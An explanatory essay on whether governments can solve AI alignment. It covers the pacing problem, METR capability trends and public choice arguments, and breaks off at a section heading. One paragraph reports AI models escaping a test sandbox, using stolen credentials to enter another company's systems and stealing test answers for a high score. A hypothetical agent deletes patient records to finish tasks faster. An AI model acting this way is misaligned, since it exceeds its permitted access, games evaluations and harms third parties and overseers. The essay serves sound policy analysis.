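# Can governments be trusted to solve AI alignment? The case for and against delegating safety to the state

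## What it would mean for government to solve AI alignment

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously think government is poorly suited to this task because it learns slowly, lacks expertise and has the wrong incentives. Others reply that the companies building AI are in a race that only a binding outside authority can slow.

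A reader can accept much of the case for delegating AI safety to the state and much of the case against it. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California appealed to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They conceded that AI would probably advance faster than governments were then acting. They asked the developers to negotiate a slowdown among themselves that third parties could verify, and added that no such deal would replace government action. These legislators evidently think the state can do some things about alignment but not others, or not in time, so it helps to identify what those things are.

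### Alignment and misuse

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well on a mathematical objective, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains why the result can differ from what anyone wanted. The objective usually captures only part of the developers' purpose. Predicting the next word of a text, for example, is not the same as giving accurate and helpful answers. Developers add further training to close the gap, but the corrections may fail in situations training did not cover, such as a request in a language rare in the training data. Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions.

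According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they took the answers to the test. Because correct answers earned a high score, stealing them was one way to do well.

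Misuse is different. Here a person sets out to do harm and uses an AI system as the instrument. A model that writes malicious software for a thief may be doing exactly what its user intends, and making it more faithful to its users would only make it a better accomplice. (Bengio and colleagues note that "alignment" can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, which is part of why the two problems get mixed up.)

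Governments have long experience with misuse of technology, where there is a culprit for the police to look for. With misalignment there may be no wrongdoer, and the fault may stay hidden until someone gives the system more freedom to act. Governments also have no finished remedy to impose. When legislators made seat belts compulsory, engineers already knew how to make them. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A law requiring such systems to be aligned would demand something nobody yet knows how to do.

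### Five jobs for a government

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates three things that safe development depends on: progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate how risky it is, and the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. These correspond roughly to research, testing and enforcing limits. A list of jobs for governments should also include writing the standards and building the technology. A government could be good at some of these five jobs and bad at others.

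- Funding or doing alignment research. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that compulsory safety tests before release would be effective and thinks a comprehensive global treaty futile. Yet Koonin wants public money for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its insides. A government might pay for excellent science and still have no means of restraining anybody.
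- Setting safety standards. Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by spending more computing power while it answers questions, after training is over. Officials could enforce such a threshold flawlessly and miss a dangerous model.
- Testing models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies may share new models with federal evaluators. As Koonin describes it, the order is voluntary and rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. Evaluators working under it could find a serious fault and lack the authority to stop a release.
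- Enforcing limits on developers. The same administration had already shown that it could stop one. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The government acted fast, with few rules and little transparency, so it managed the enforcement without doing much of the standard-setting.
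- Building advanced AI itself. The nearest precedent is nuclear technology. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, observes that governments raced one another to build the most dangerous weapons in existence while cracking down on civilian use, and that the nuclear power industry is now "worse than stagnant". On that account states were highly capable builders and poor regulators.

Some evidence suggests that this unevenness is normal. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, scored the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation. They were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability, and fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting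 incidents and near misses. The scores measure preparation on paper, so they are weak evidence of how well these countries' institutions would perform in a crisis.

The jobs also differ in how much skill they require. A commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a forum post about the economist's views, agreed with Cochrane that government regulation would probably go badly. For that reason, the commenter preferred an international pause, which requires less competence on technical detail. That seems right, though verifying a pause across borders would take skills of its own. A pause also wouldn't align AI systems by itself, but would give researchers more time to work on the problem.

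### Regulation, licensing, liability and voluntary commitments

Regulation here means binding rules that a public authority can enforce with penalties. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) describes several forms, some stricter than others. Disclosure requires a developer to publish information about a system, and registration requires it to give information to a regulator. An audit checks whether the system complies with a rule or standard. Licensing, the most demanding form, requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The paper estimates that a licensing regime would take months, if not years, to establish, because it needs a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who qualifies and agreed tests.

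Under liability law, courts make a developer pay for harm it has caused, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take care beforehand. This appeals to people who doubt officials' expertise, because nobody in government has to know in advance which precaution is right. But a victim has to trace the harm to somebody's choice. Bengio and colleagues think this may be hard with AI, because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built a product on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user. A lawsuit also does little about a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's assets.

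A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a developer can take back. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which abandoned a safety guarantee for its new models, saying it saw little sense in binding itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

### Market failure and government failure

Economists speak of market failure when people and firms, each acting sensibly for themselves, produce a worse result than another available arrangement would. The usual cause is that whoever makes a decision does not bear all of its costs. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $50 million and cut the chance of a $200 billion accident by one in a thousand. The testing is worth $200 million to society, so it ought to happen. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the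 testing is worth only $20 million to the developer, and it will skip the test. Bengio and colleagues see this pattern in AI, where many harms fall on third parties, and they add that a firm that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Koonin argues that companies also underinvest in interpretability research because its benefits go to everyone.

Government failure, the counterpart of market failure, is a public intervention that leaves people worse off than an available alternative would have, because the officials involved lacked knowledge or had their own motives. In the same example, suppose a regulator orders the month of testing but chooses a poor test that cuts the chance of an accident by only one in ten thousand. The market failure was real, but the country now spends $50 million to get $20 million worth of safety.

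Tabarrok's essay describes a government as thousands of people looking after their own welfare, only loosely aligned with one another or with the public. Its central argument is that flaws in companies' incentives therefore don't justify government involvement unless there is reason to think governments can reliably improve those incentives.

The point is sound, but it applies to both sides. Even if politicians are short-sighted, a $50 million test is still worth only $20 million to the developer. Anyone who wants to leave alignment to the companies has to show that they would do better than a flawed regulator, and anyone who wants a regulator has to show the reverse. Tabarrok mostly fears that governments will restrain private AI while pushing ahead with military AI. A reader replied beneath the essay that government involvement does not rise or fall as a single quantity. A state can leave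 companies alone and still pour money into military AI, and since commercial developers do much of the basic science, slowing them would slow military AI too. The reply seriously weakens the military example, because it separates building AI from enforcing limits on it, but it does not address the general worry about incentives.

People also disagree about what bad regulation would do. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little, and that a badly made rule will very often just slow AI down by accident. Tabarrok also expects government control to slow AI overall, but thinks it would speed up the most dystopian uses relative to the rest. An incompetent government would therefore be tolerable if Grace is right, but could be worse than none if Tabarrok is.

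### From voters to machines

Much of the distrust of government stems from the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to serve your interests (the principal's) when you cannot fully observe them. AI regulation involves a chain of these problems. Voters choose legislators, but few voters can tell whether a safety bill would work. Legislators leave agency staff to apply the bill, but few legislators could tell a rigorous test of a model from a superficial one. The staff then oversee companies that know far more than they do. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays private. Guha and colleagues warn that legislators who rely on the industry to understand AI are open to regulatory capture, in which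 a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

Without government, there would still be a chain of delegation. Shareholders would depend on managers, and managers on engineers, but the public would be part of the chain only as customers.

The AI system is the last link in the chain. Researchers often describe alignment itself as a principal-agent problem, with the developer as principal and the system as agent. The comparison is loose, because economists' models usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts can enforce the contract between them, and they rarely consider an agent much cleverer than its principal. Developers of very advanced AI could not rely on any of these conditions. The comparison is still useful because it shows that success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. A company could have a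 perfectly aligned model but use it for aims the public would reject, and a faithful regulator could oversee a company that has no idea how to control its model.

### Where the positions divide

People who would leave alignment mainly to developers, competition and the ordinary courts think government involvement is more likely to increase the danger than reduce it. Those who want a binding outside authority think no company can safely slow down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies moved some way towards this view when they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI is developed. A third group expects government to be unreliable and tries to design arrangements that allow for this. For example, Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*,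 proposed on behalf of Google an industry-backed standards body under federal oversight.

Some of this is a difference of values or temperament, and evidence will not settle it. But the positions also rest on different answers to four factual questions:

- How fast do governments act on AI, when they act at all?
- Can a government body judge whether an AI system is safe, and do so independently of the company that made it?
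- How do developers behave when no binding rule applies to them?
- What has regulation of other dangerous technologies achieved?

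## The argument that governments learn too slowly and know too little

Legislators, like engineers, improve their work by acting, seeing the result and correcting it. People who doubt that governments can help with alignment often start by arguing that each round of this process takes a government far too long for AI, and that officials know too little to make good use of the few rounds they get.

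### One round of lawmaking, one round of engineering

Suppose an AI agent working for a hospital deletes patient records because that is the quickest way to clear its task list. A government that wants to prevent a repeat would go through roughly these steps:

1. Somebody notices the harm and tells people outside the hospital and the developer.
2. A committee or agency studies what happened and whether it is likely to happen elsewhere.
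3. Legislators draft a bill, argue over it and pass it, usually leaving the technical detail to an agency.
4. The agency turns the law into specific rules.
5. Developers get some time to comply, and then inspectors start enforcing.
6. After a year or more, somebody reviews whether the rules have reduced the harm.
7. If they haven't, legislators or the agency amend them, which means going back to step 3 or 4.

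The fourth step alone can take a long time. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan describes the usual American method, called notice and comment. Regulators spend "many months or years" drafting a proposed rule, publish it for public comment, then revise it and issue a final version.

Variants of the ordinary rulemaking procedure wouldn't help much with AI. In direct final rulemaking, an agency publishes a final rule that takes effect unless someone files an adverse comment by a deadline. This works for minor, uncontroversial rules. In negotiated rulemaking, companies and public advocates agree on a draft before the agency proposes it, but the ordinary procedure still follows, so this probably reduces disputes more than it saves time.

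Some of the delay is deliberate. Margan explains that regulators want rules they can leave unchanged for years, so they wait until they understand a technology and can see that it will last. Otherwise they might put great effort into regulating something that soon disappears. They also have to settle which agency is in charge, which is harder when the same technology is used in cars, hospitals and banks.

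Suppose the study takes six months, the bill eight, the rulemaking twelve and the compliance period two. The first inspection would then come 28 months after the harm. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out the time needed for the review and the amendment.

Developers train a model, test it, fix the problems they find and test again. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the nonprofit METR publishes its measurements of AI systems, gives one indication of how long the testing takes. METR's staff first get access to a new model, try it on a small set of tasks and choose the software through which it will use tools. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes about a day. In practice things break, and people have to check whether the model cheated, so the whole process typically takes at least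 one or two weeks.

Fixing a fault can take longer than finding it, especially if the developer has to retrain the model. Meanwhile, new models arrive quickly. METR added measurements for four OpenAI models between 19 November 2025 and 10 April 2026, about seven weeks apart on average. At that pace, about 18 more would appear during a 28-month regulatory round.

This comparison overstates the developers' advantage, though. A short feedback loop helps only with faults that tests can catch, and tests can miss misalignment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a similar limit on AI training. Training by trial and error has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined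 or slow to confirm. If alignment is mostly a problem of this harder kind, a company could go through sixty rounds while a government went through one, and correct the wrong thing in many of them.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Some lag is normal, since nobody can write sensible rules for something that doesn't exist yet. It becomes a problem when it lasts so long that the rules no longer fit the technology.

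According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that regulators faced this problem with robotics, biotechnology and other technologies. The article's example is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years. Negotiators spent the final weeks of their talks in 2023 arguing about a kind of model that the draft had not anticipated.

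The Collingridge dilemma explains why it would have been hard for the EU to act sooner. Early in a technology's life, a government could control it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to control. Later the effects are clear, but people and businesses depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change. In 2021 the Commission could have written rules for general-purpose models before much of an industry had grown up around them, but it didn't see the need. Two years later the need was clear, but companies were lobbying to keep their models out of the Act.

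Some companies make the second half of the dilemma part of their business plan. They grow quickly in markets where the law is unclear or hostile, then call on their customers to pressure politicians, so that they are too popular to ban by the time regulators are ready to act. Margan gives the example of Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick.

One response is to accept the first half of the dilemma and wait. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They think mistakes in statutes are unusually hard to undo, because firms reorganise around a new law and some come to depend on it. A bad rule can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers put potentially toxic flame retardants into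 furniture across the country before the health risks became clear.

If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want them to use three devices. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays its start until some condition is met, for example that the agency has enough experts to enforce it. A compulsory review later checks whether the law achieved its purpose. All three are meant to build the missing parts of the feedback loop into the statute. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will use them, because voters reward visible action more than careful revision. They would rather leave most questions to the courts, which can apply old principles of negligence and product liability to new facts.

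That advice suits harms that are individually small. If a chatbot defames people, judges can learn from the early cases and improve the law for later ones. But the first serious failure of a very capable AI system could be a catastrophe, and there may be no later cases in which to apply the lesson. The same objection applies to developers who rely on trial and error. Dickinson and Frazier do accept narrow, temporary statutes for novel risks to whole systems, which leaves room for some legislation on alignment, but they offer little guidance on how to write such statutes before anyone has seen the harm.

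### How far a capability moves while a rule is on its way

Simple arithmetic illustrates the pacing problem. If a capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *T* months to arrive, the capability doubles *T/d* times in that time, growing by a factor of 2^(*T/d*).

With *T* = 28 and *d* = 7, the capability doubles four times and grows 16-fold. With *d* = 4, it doubles seven times and grows 128-fold. The table gives the growth for some other delays.

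| Delay before the rule or fix arrives | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05 times | 1.09 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 28 months | 16 times | 128 times |

Because the delay is in the exponent, halving it reduces the growth to its square root, from 128-fold to about 11-fold. Slowing the technology so that it takes twice as long to double has the same effect on growth. Verfassungsblog presents these as the two possible remedies for the pacing problem and describes faster oversight as the less controversial one.

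The best-known measure of capability for this purpose is METR's time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete it, and the time horizon is the length at which it expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

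METR (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent growth has been faster. In November 2026, Newsroom America gave the doubling time as four months and reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's latest update. Over 28 months, task length would grow 16-fold at the original rate and 128-fold at the four-month rate, and the larger figure is closer to the current pace. At that rate, a government that started work on a rule when the best models could handle one-hour tasks would, 28 months later, be enforcing it on models that could handle 128-hour tasks, or more than three weeks of full-time human work.

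The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But even a change that small has a large effect on growth over 28 months, which would be about 82-fold if the true doubling time were 10% above four months and about 219-fold if it were 10% below.

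A 128-fold increase is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects how we read the early part of the trend, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length outside that range.

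*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a bigger challenge. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. METR's tasks are tidy and come with clear criteria for success, which real jobs often lack.

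If Naam is right, *d* is much larger than four months for messy work, and a regulator would need to ask which capability a rule covers. Many of METR's tasks are in software and cybersecurity, so the short doubling time is probably the relevant one for a rule on AI hacking. Regulators might have more time to write a rule on AI managers or AI doctors.

The doubling time, *d*, could also shorten. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. The four-month figure may already include some of that speed-up. But if the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a 28-month rulemaking, the capability would double three and a half times in the first half and seven times in the second, reaching about 1,450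 times its starting level.

### Which rules go stale

Rules that set a fixed capability threshold become outdated quickly. Suppose the best model can handle one-hour tasks, and officials set the threshold at eight hours because they want strict testing only for a few exceptional models. If the length of task the best model can handle doubles every four months, it reaches the threshold after a year. By the time the rule takes effect at 28 months, the best model can handle 128-hour tasks, and the rule covers models that can handle tasks only a sixteenth as long. Dickinson and Frazier make this complaint about the computing-power thresholds in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, two bills aimed at the most advanced models. They expect many more models to pass the thresholds than the drafters intended.

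Rules that name a test have the same problem. METR released a new version of its task set at the end of January 2026, with more long tasks, partly so that models wouldn't soon outgrow it. By 8 May, about 14 weeks later, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A bill that named the test in January might have been out of date before its first committee hearing. Replacing a test is also slow. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in general.

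Other rules hardly depend on how capable the models are. A duty to report incidents might require a developer to tell the government whenever its model enters a computer system without permission, and that rule would still apply if the model were 128 times as capable. Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing an employee who warns officials about a danger, whatever the danger is. Both rules are defined by what people or systems do, so they need updating less often.

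Officials can't study a harm until they hear about it, and at present they depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. METR had an unusual degree of access when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at one company. Yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omitted a majority of the most informative evidence, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern, but officials who read the published version still get the conclusions without most of the reasons for them. Governments are also at a disadvantage because most AI experts work for private companies, whereas the nuclear physicists who advised on arms control were often government employees.

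These rules are durable, but they don't require anyone to build a safe system, and they can still become outdated. Dickinson and Frazier point to the US Copyright Act of 1976, in which Congress tried to plan ahead by covering works in any medium "now known or later developed". Courts are still struggling to apply it to AI. Reports are also useless if nobody in government can interpret them.

There are some compromises between the two kinds of rule. An outcome-based rule sets a measurable result and lets companies decide how to reach it, so it can still apply when methods change. Margan warns that companies may then pursue the measured result and neglect the problem behind it, much as misaligned AI systems do. Another option is to let an agency update the details. Under EU law, the Commission can sometimes amend the less essential parts of an act without the full legislative procedure. The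 European Parliament and the Council can each object, but they no longer have to actively approve the change, which speeds up the process but somewhat weakens democratic control.

### Do governments need a known safety standard first?

Slow learning would matter less if officials knew from the start what to require. In about 2019, people on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is discussed, debated whether AI policy work was worthwhile at all. One participant, then new to the subject, argued that governments could help only after researchers had solved the hard parts of alignment, and that government involvement before then was much more likely to do damage. The participant held this view tentatively, with 60 to 75% confidence.

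The sceptic reasoned that governments act sensibly only when there is a very clear safety standard that everybody knows. Without one, frightened legislators would strike a compromise based on partial understanding, and put more or less random obstacles in front of the people trying to solve the problem. The sceptic doubted that most governments could identify promising batteries for electric cars, let alone promising research in a field where the experts disagree. DARPA and IARPA, research agencies of the US military and intelligence services, were a partial exception because they start many projects and end most of them early, but even they would need a clear target.

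The sceptic could see ordinary policy having a major effect only if three conditions held together:

1. No single project suddenly pulls far ahead of the others. If one did, its staff would know more about managing the situation than any official could. The government might take the project over, as in the Manhattan Project, but the sceptic didn't count that as policy in the usual sense.
2. Researchers have alignment solutions, and it is common knowledge that they work. Otherwise the law has no way to separate acceptable systems from dangerous ones, and the only thing left to do is ban AI, or AI above some size. The sceptic thought that was a non-starter.
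3. Those solutions cost more than unsafe methods. If safe AI were just as cheap and useful, developers would choose it anyway.

When all three hold, alignment resembles pollution. Everyone knows the clean method but is tempted to use the dirty one, so governments should tax or ban the dirty one. They would have to do this worldwide, or some countries would gain by staying out.

The sceptic also described an extreme scenario in which a global coalition would build safe AI, make it illegal for anyone else to build advanced AI, and monitor the world's computing hardware to enforce the ban. The sceptic thought this might be good but found it totally implausible.

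Another participant replied that these conditions were too strict. Telling whether a system is safe seems easier than making an arbitrary system safe, so a government could refuse anything doubtful without knowing how to fix it. The participant admitted that this was mostly an intuition, and people still disagree about how well anyone can judge alignment work. Officials also don't have to pick research projects themselves, because they can ask experts to allocate the money. A company that spends twice as much as its rivals to build a safer system may go out of business, but a government has far more resources and could build it anyway.

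The respondent also questioned whether a ban had no chance of being adopted, arguing that if humanity had good reason to be 90% confident that AI above a certain size would kill everyone, every country would want the ban out of self-interest. Climate change is different, since each country does best if it keeps emitting while the others stop. Even if nobody knew what size was dangerous, governments could forbid most development and let a few researchers look for the threshold very carefully.

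The reply about funding seems partly right. Somebody still has to choose the experts, and a minister who can't judge alignment research may not be good at judging alignment researchers. But a bad grant mostly wastes money and, unlike a bad rule, doesn't bind everyone. A government could fund nine useless projects and one good one and still benefit overall.

The second condition matters most now because it doesn't yet hold for AI far more capable than people. By the sceptic's own reasoning, then, ordinary policy can't yet have a major effect. But this conclusion applies only to what the sceptic had in mind, which was laws that distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would be useful even before anyone had a solution.

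### Detailed rules and a simple halt

Governments' slow learning and limited knowledge make a strong case against detailed technical rules. To write such a rule, officials have to know which training method or test keeps a model safe. Nobody is sure of that today, and the models will have changed by the time the rule applies. A law requiring today's favourite technique might also keep developers using it after researchers have found something better.

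The argument is weaker against a simple halt. To stop companies from training more powerful models, officials need to know who has the necessary computers and have the power to order those companies to stop, but they don't need a theory of why models misbehave. The sceptic's objection that bans were politically hopeless concerns political will and has little to do with how much officials understand. If a halt stops a capability from growing, *d* is infinite, *T/d* is zero and the growth factor is 1, so the slower parts of government get a chance to catch up.

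A halt would still take time to enact if legislators started from nothing. In March 2023 thousands of people, including many AI experts, signed an open letter calling for a temporary moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Verfassungsblog responded by urging policymakers to work out how an emergency brake on AI would work in practice, in case they needed one soon. Planning ahead seems sensible, because most of the delay in the regulatory loop comes from creating new powers. Governments can use existing powers quickly, as the US did in 2026 when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models. Legislators could pass the brake in advance and leave it dormant, much as a sunrise clause delays a law until certain conditions are met.

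Officials would still have to answer some technical questions. They would need to tighten a limit on computing power whenever researchers found a way to get more capability from the same computers. A limit on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would require a way to measure power, and such measures become less useful over time.

The hardest part would be deciding when to lift a halt. Somebody would have to judge that the next generation of systems is safe enough to build, and the sceptic thought governments couldn't make that judgement. If the respondent was right that danger is easier to recognise than safety, officials could lift the halt in stages and reimpose it at the first bad sign. If not, they would have to keep it in place until researchers produced a standard that everyone could recognise, or give way when the public and the companies lost patience.

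## The argument that governments have the wrong incentives

A government could learn quickly, employ excellent alignment researchers and still make AI more dangerous, if the people running it had stronger reasons to do something else. Maxwell Tabarrok makes this case in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, in roughly four steps:

1. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who can't vote in the next election, because they live abroad or haven't been born yet. Politicians will therefore mostly ignore it.
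2. Politicians do care about military rivals, so they will push some of the most dangerous uses of AI forward.
3. At home, they protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.
4. If safety advocates manage to change any of this, other people may turn the new laws to opposite ends.

Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are also poor and that competition may push AI forward too fast, but he thinks government involvement would probably increase the worst risks and lose some of the benefits.

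### Costs beyond the border and the next election

Tabarrok supports the first step with examples from debt and climate policy. Governments pass trillions of dollars in costs to future generations and spend billions subsidising fossil fuels. The mismatch looks even larger with AI. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so a US government that counted only its own residents would ignore about 96% of the people a global catastrophe would kill.

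The 4% of the benefit that goes to Americans should still be enough to motivate the US government, though. Suppose a safety programme would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, and officials value preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. With 340 million residents, the programme would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. Even a completely selfish country should pay for that. Climate change is a poor comparison, because a country can emit carbon and leave much of the damage to others, but no country would survive human extinction.

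Electoral terms are the more serious problem. A politician gets little credit for preventing a disaster that would have happened under a successor. When Tabarrok wrote in April 2024, it was reasonable to think the danger was several elections away, but that is less clear now. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might arrive in 2027. If so, the current US president would still be in office.

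Tabarrok also wrote that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment. That now looks wrong, since several US states have laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Readers on the *AI Regulation is Unsafe* thread offered counterexamples at the time. One pointed out that the US commerce secretary had just given Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, a senior post at the government's new AI safety institute. Another worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and researches their safety, and reported that capable colleagues there took misalignment seriously. The same reader called the situation "contingent and precious", which seems right, because a later government can change such a body's purpose.

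### Are companies any more far-sighted?

Politicians may think only as far as the next election, but companies might look no further than the next quarter. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* asked why anyone would then entrust human survival to companies.

Tabarrok replied that the price of an asset reflects what it will earn in future. A farmer who is about to retire still looks after the soil, because exhausting it in the last season would lower the price of the farm. A politician nearing the end of a final term has no comparable asset to sell.

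This is a good answer to the charge that companies are short-sighted, but it doesn't deal with harm to other people. The farmer owns the soil, whereas most victims of an AI disaster would own no part of the company responsible. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $5 billion. So they would rationally refuse to spend $10 billion to remove the risk.

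Share prices are an even worse guide to extinction risk. An investor gains nothing by avoiding a company that might kill everyone, because if it did, the investor's other shares wouldn't pay out either.

The commenter also thought Tabarrok's argument proved too much, because if representatives followed only their own interests, they would sell every decision to the highest bidder and elections would be pointless. Voters care about what happens after a politician leaves office, and they can choose candidates who do too. Parties also outlast their leaders and have later elections to win. So governments probably handle the long term somewhat better than the retiring politician in Tabarrok's example, though their record on debt suggests they don't handle it well.

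### Military AI

Governments will use AI against one another whether or not they regulate companies. Tabarrok cites autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel, and the US military's AI contracts with Palantir and Anduril. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* also predicts that governments will train larger models of their own, perhaps with less interest or skill in making them safe, and will use AI for propaganda and predictive policing.

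All of this may be true, but the essay's critics pointed out that a government can restrain civilian developers, fund military AI, or do both. Another reader added that governments have already noticed AI, so leaving companies alone won't keep officials from working on it. On this view, anyone who fears that the state will do alignment badly should want laws that restrict the state's own projects.

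Tabarrok's concern is still relevant to exemptions. A law that limited large training runs but exempted the defence ministry would leave out some of the systems most likely to be dangerous. The concern would also matter a great deal if a government took over AI development itself, as governments did with nuclear weapons. Neither possibility is a strong reason to oppose rules such as a duty on companies to report accidents.

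### Why small groups tend to win

The third step comes from public choice theory, the economic study of politicians, officials and voters as people who respond to their own incentives. Two of its best-known works are Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971).

Olson asked why some groups organise to defend their interests and others don't. Suppose a compulsory safety test would cost five AI developers $40 million each, and would be worth $2 to each of 300 million citizens. The country would gain $600 million and lose $200 million, so it should require the test. But each developer would be willing to spend several million dollars on lobbyists to stop it, while no citizen would give up an afternoon for $2. Citizens also get the benefit whether or not they campaign for it, so each can leave the work to somebody else.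 Legislators then hear mostly from the developers, and may reject the test even if nobody takes a bribe.

Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators. An industry can gain a lot from the state's power to restrict competition, and it can offer politicians votes and money in return. Stigler therefore expected industries to seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is the classic form of regulatory capture. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

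People with honest motives can help businesses get rules that hold back their competitors. Economists tell a story about Baptists, who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. R Street, a US think tank that favours limited government, puts AI safety advocates in the position of the Baptists. The bootleggers would be large developers who hope that safety rules will hold back smaller ones.

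Tabarrok's example is a 2023 congressional hearing on AI. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Record companies and newspapers know what they want from AI policy and have lobbyists in Washington to ask for it.

But Olson's theory doesn't favour leaving AI companies alone. Frontier developers are a small, rich, well-organised group, while the people they might harm are numerous and scattered. We should therefore expect too little safety regulation, at least where it would cost the developers money. If a country has no rules at all, that may be because the industry lobbied against them.

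### When advocates get the law they asked for

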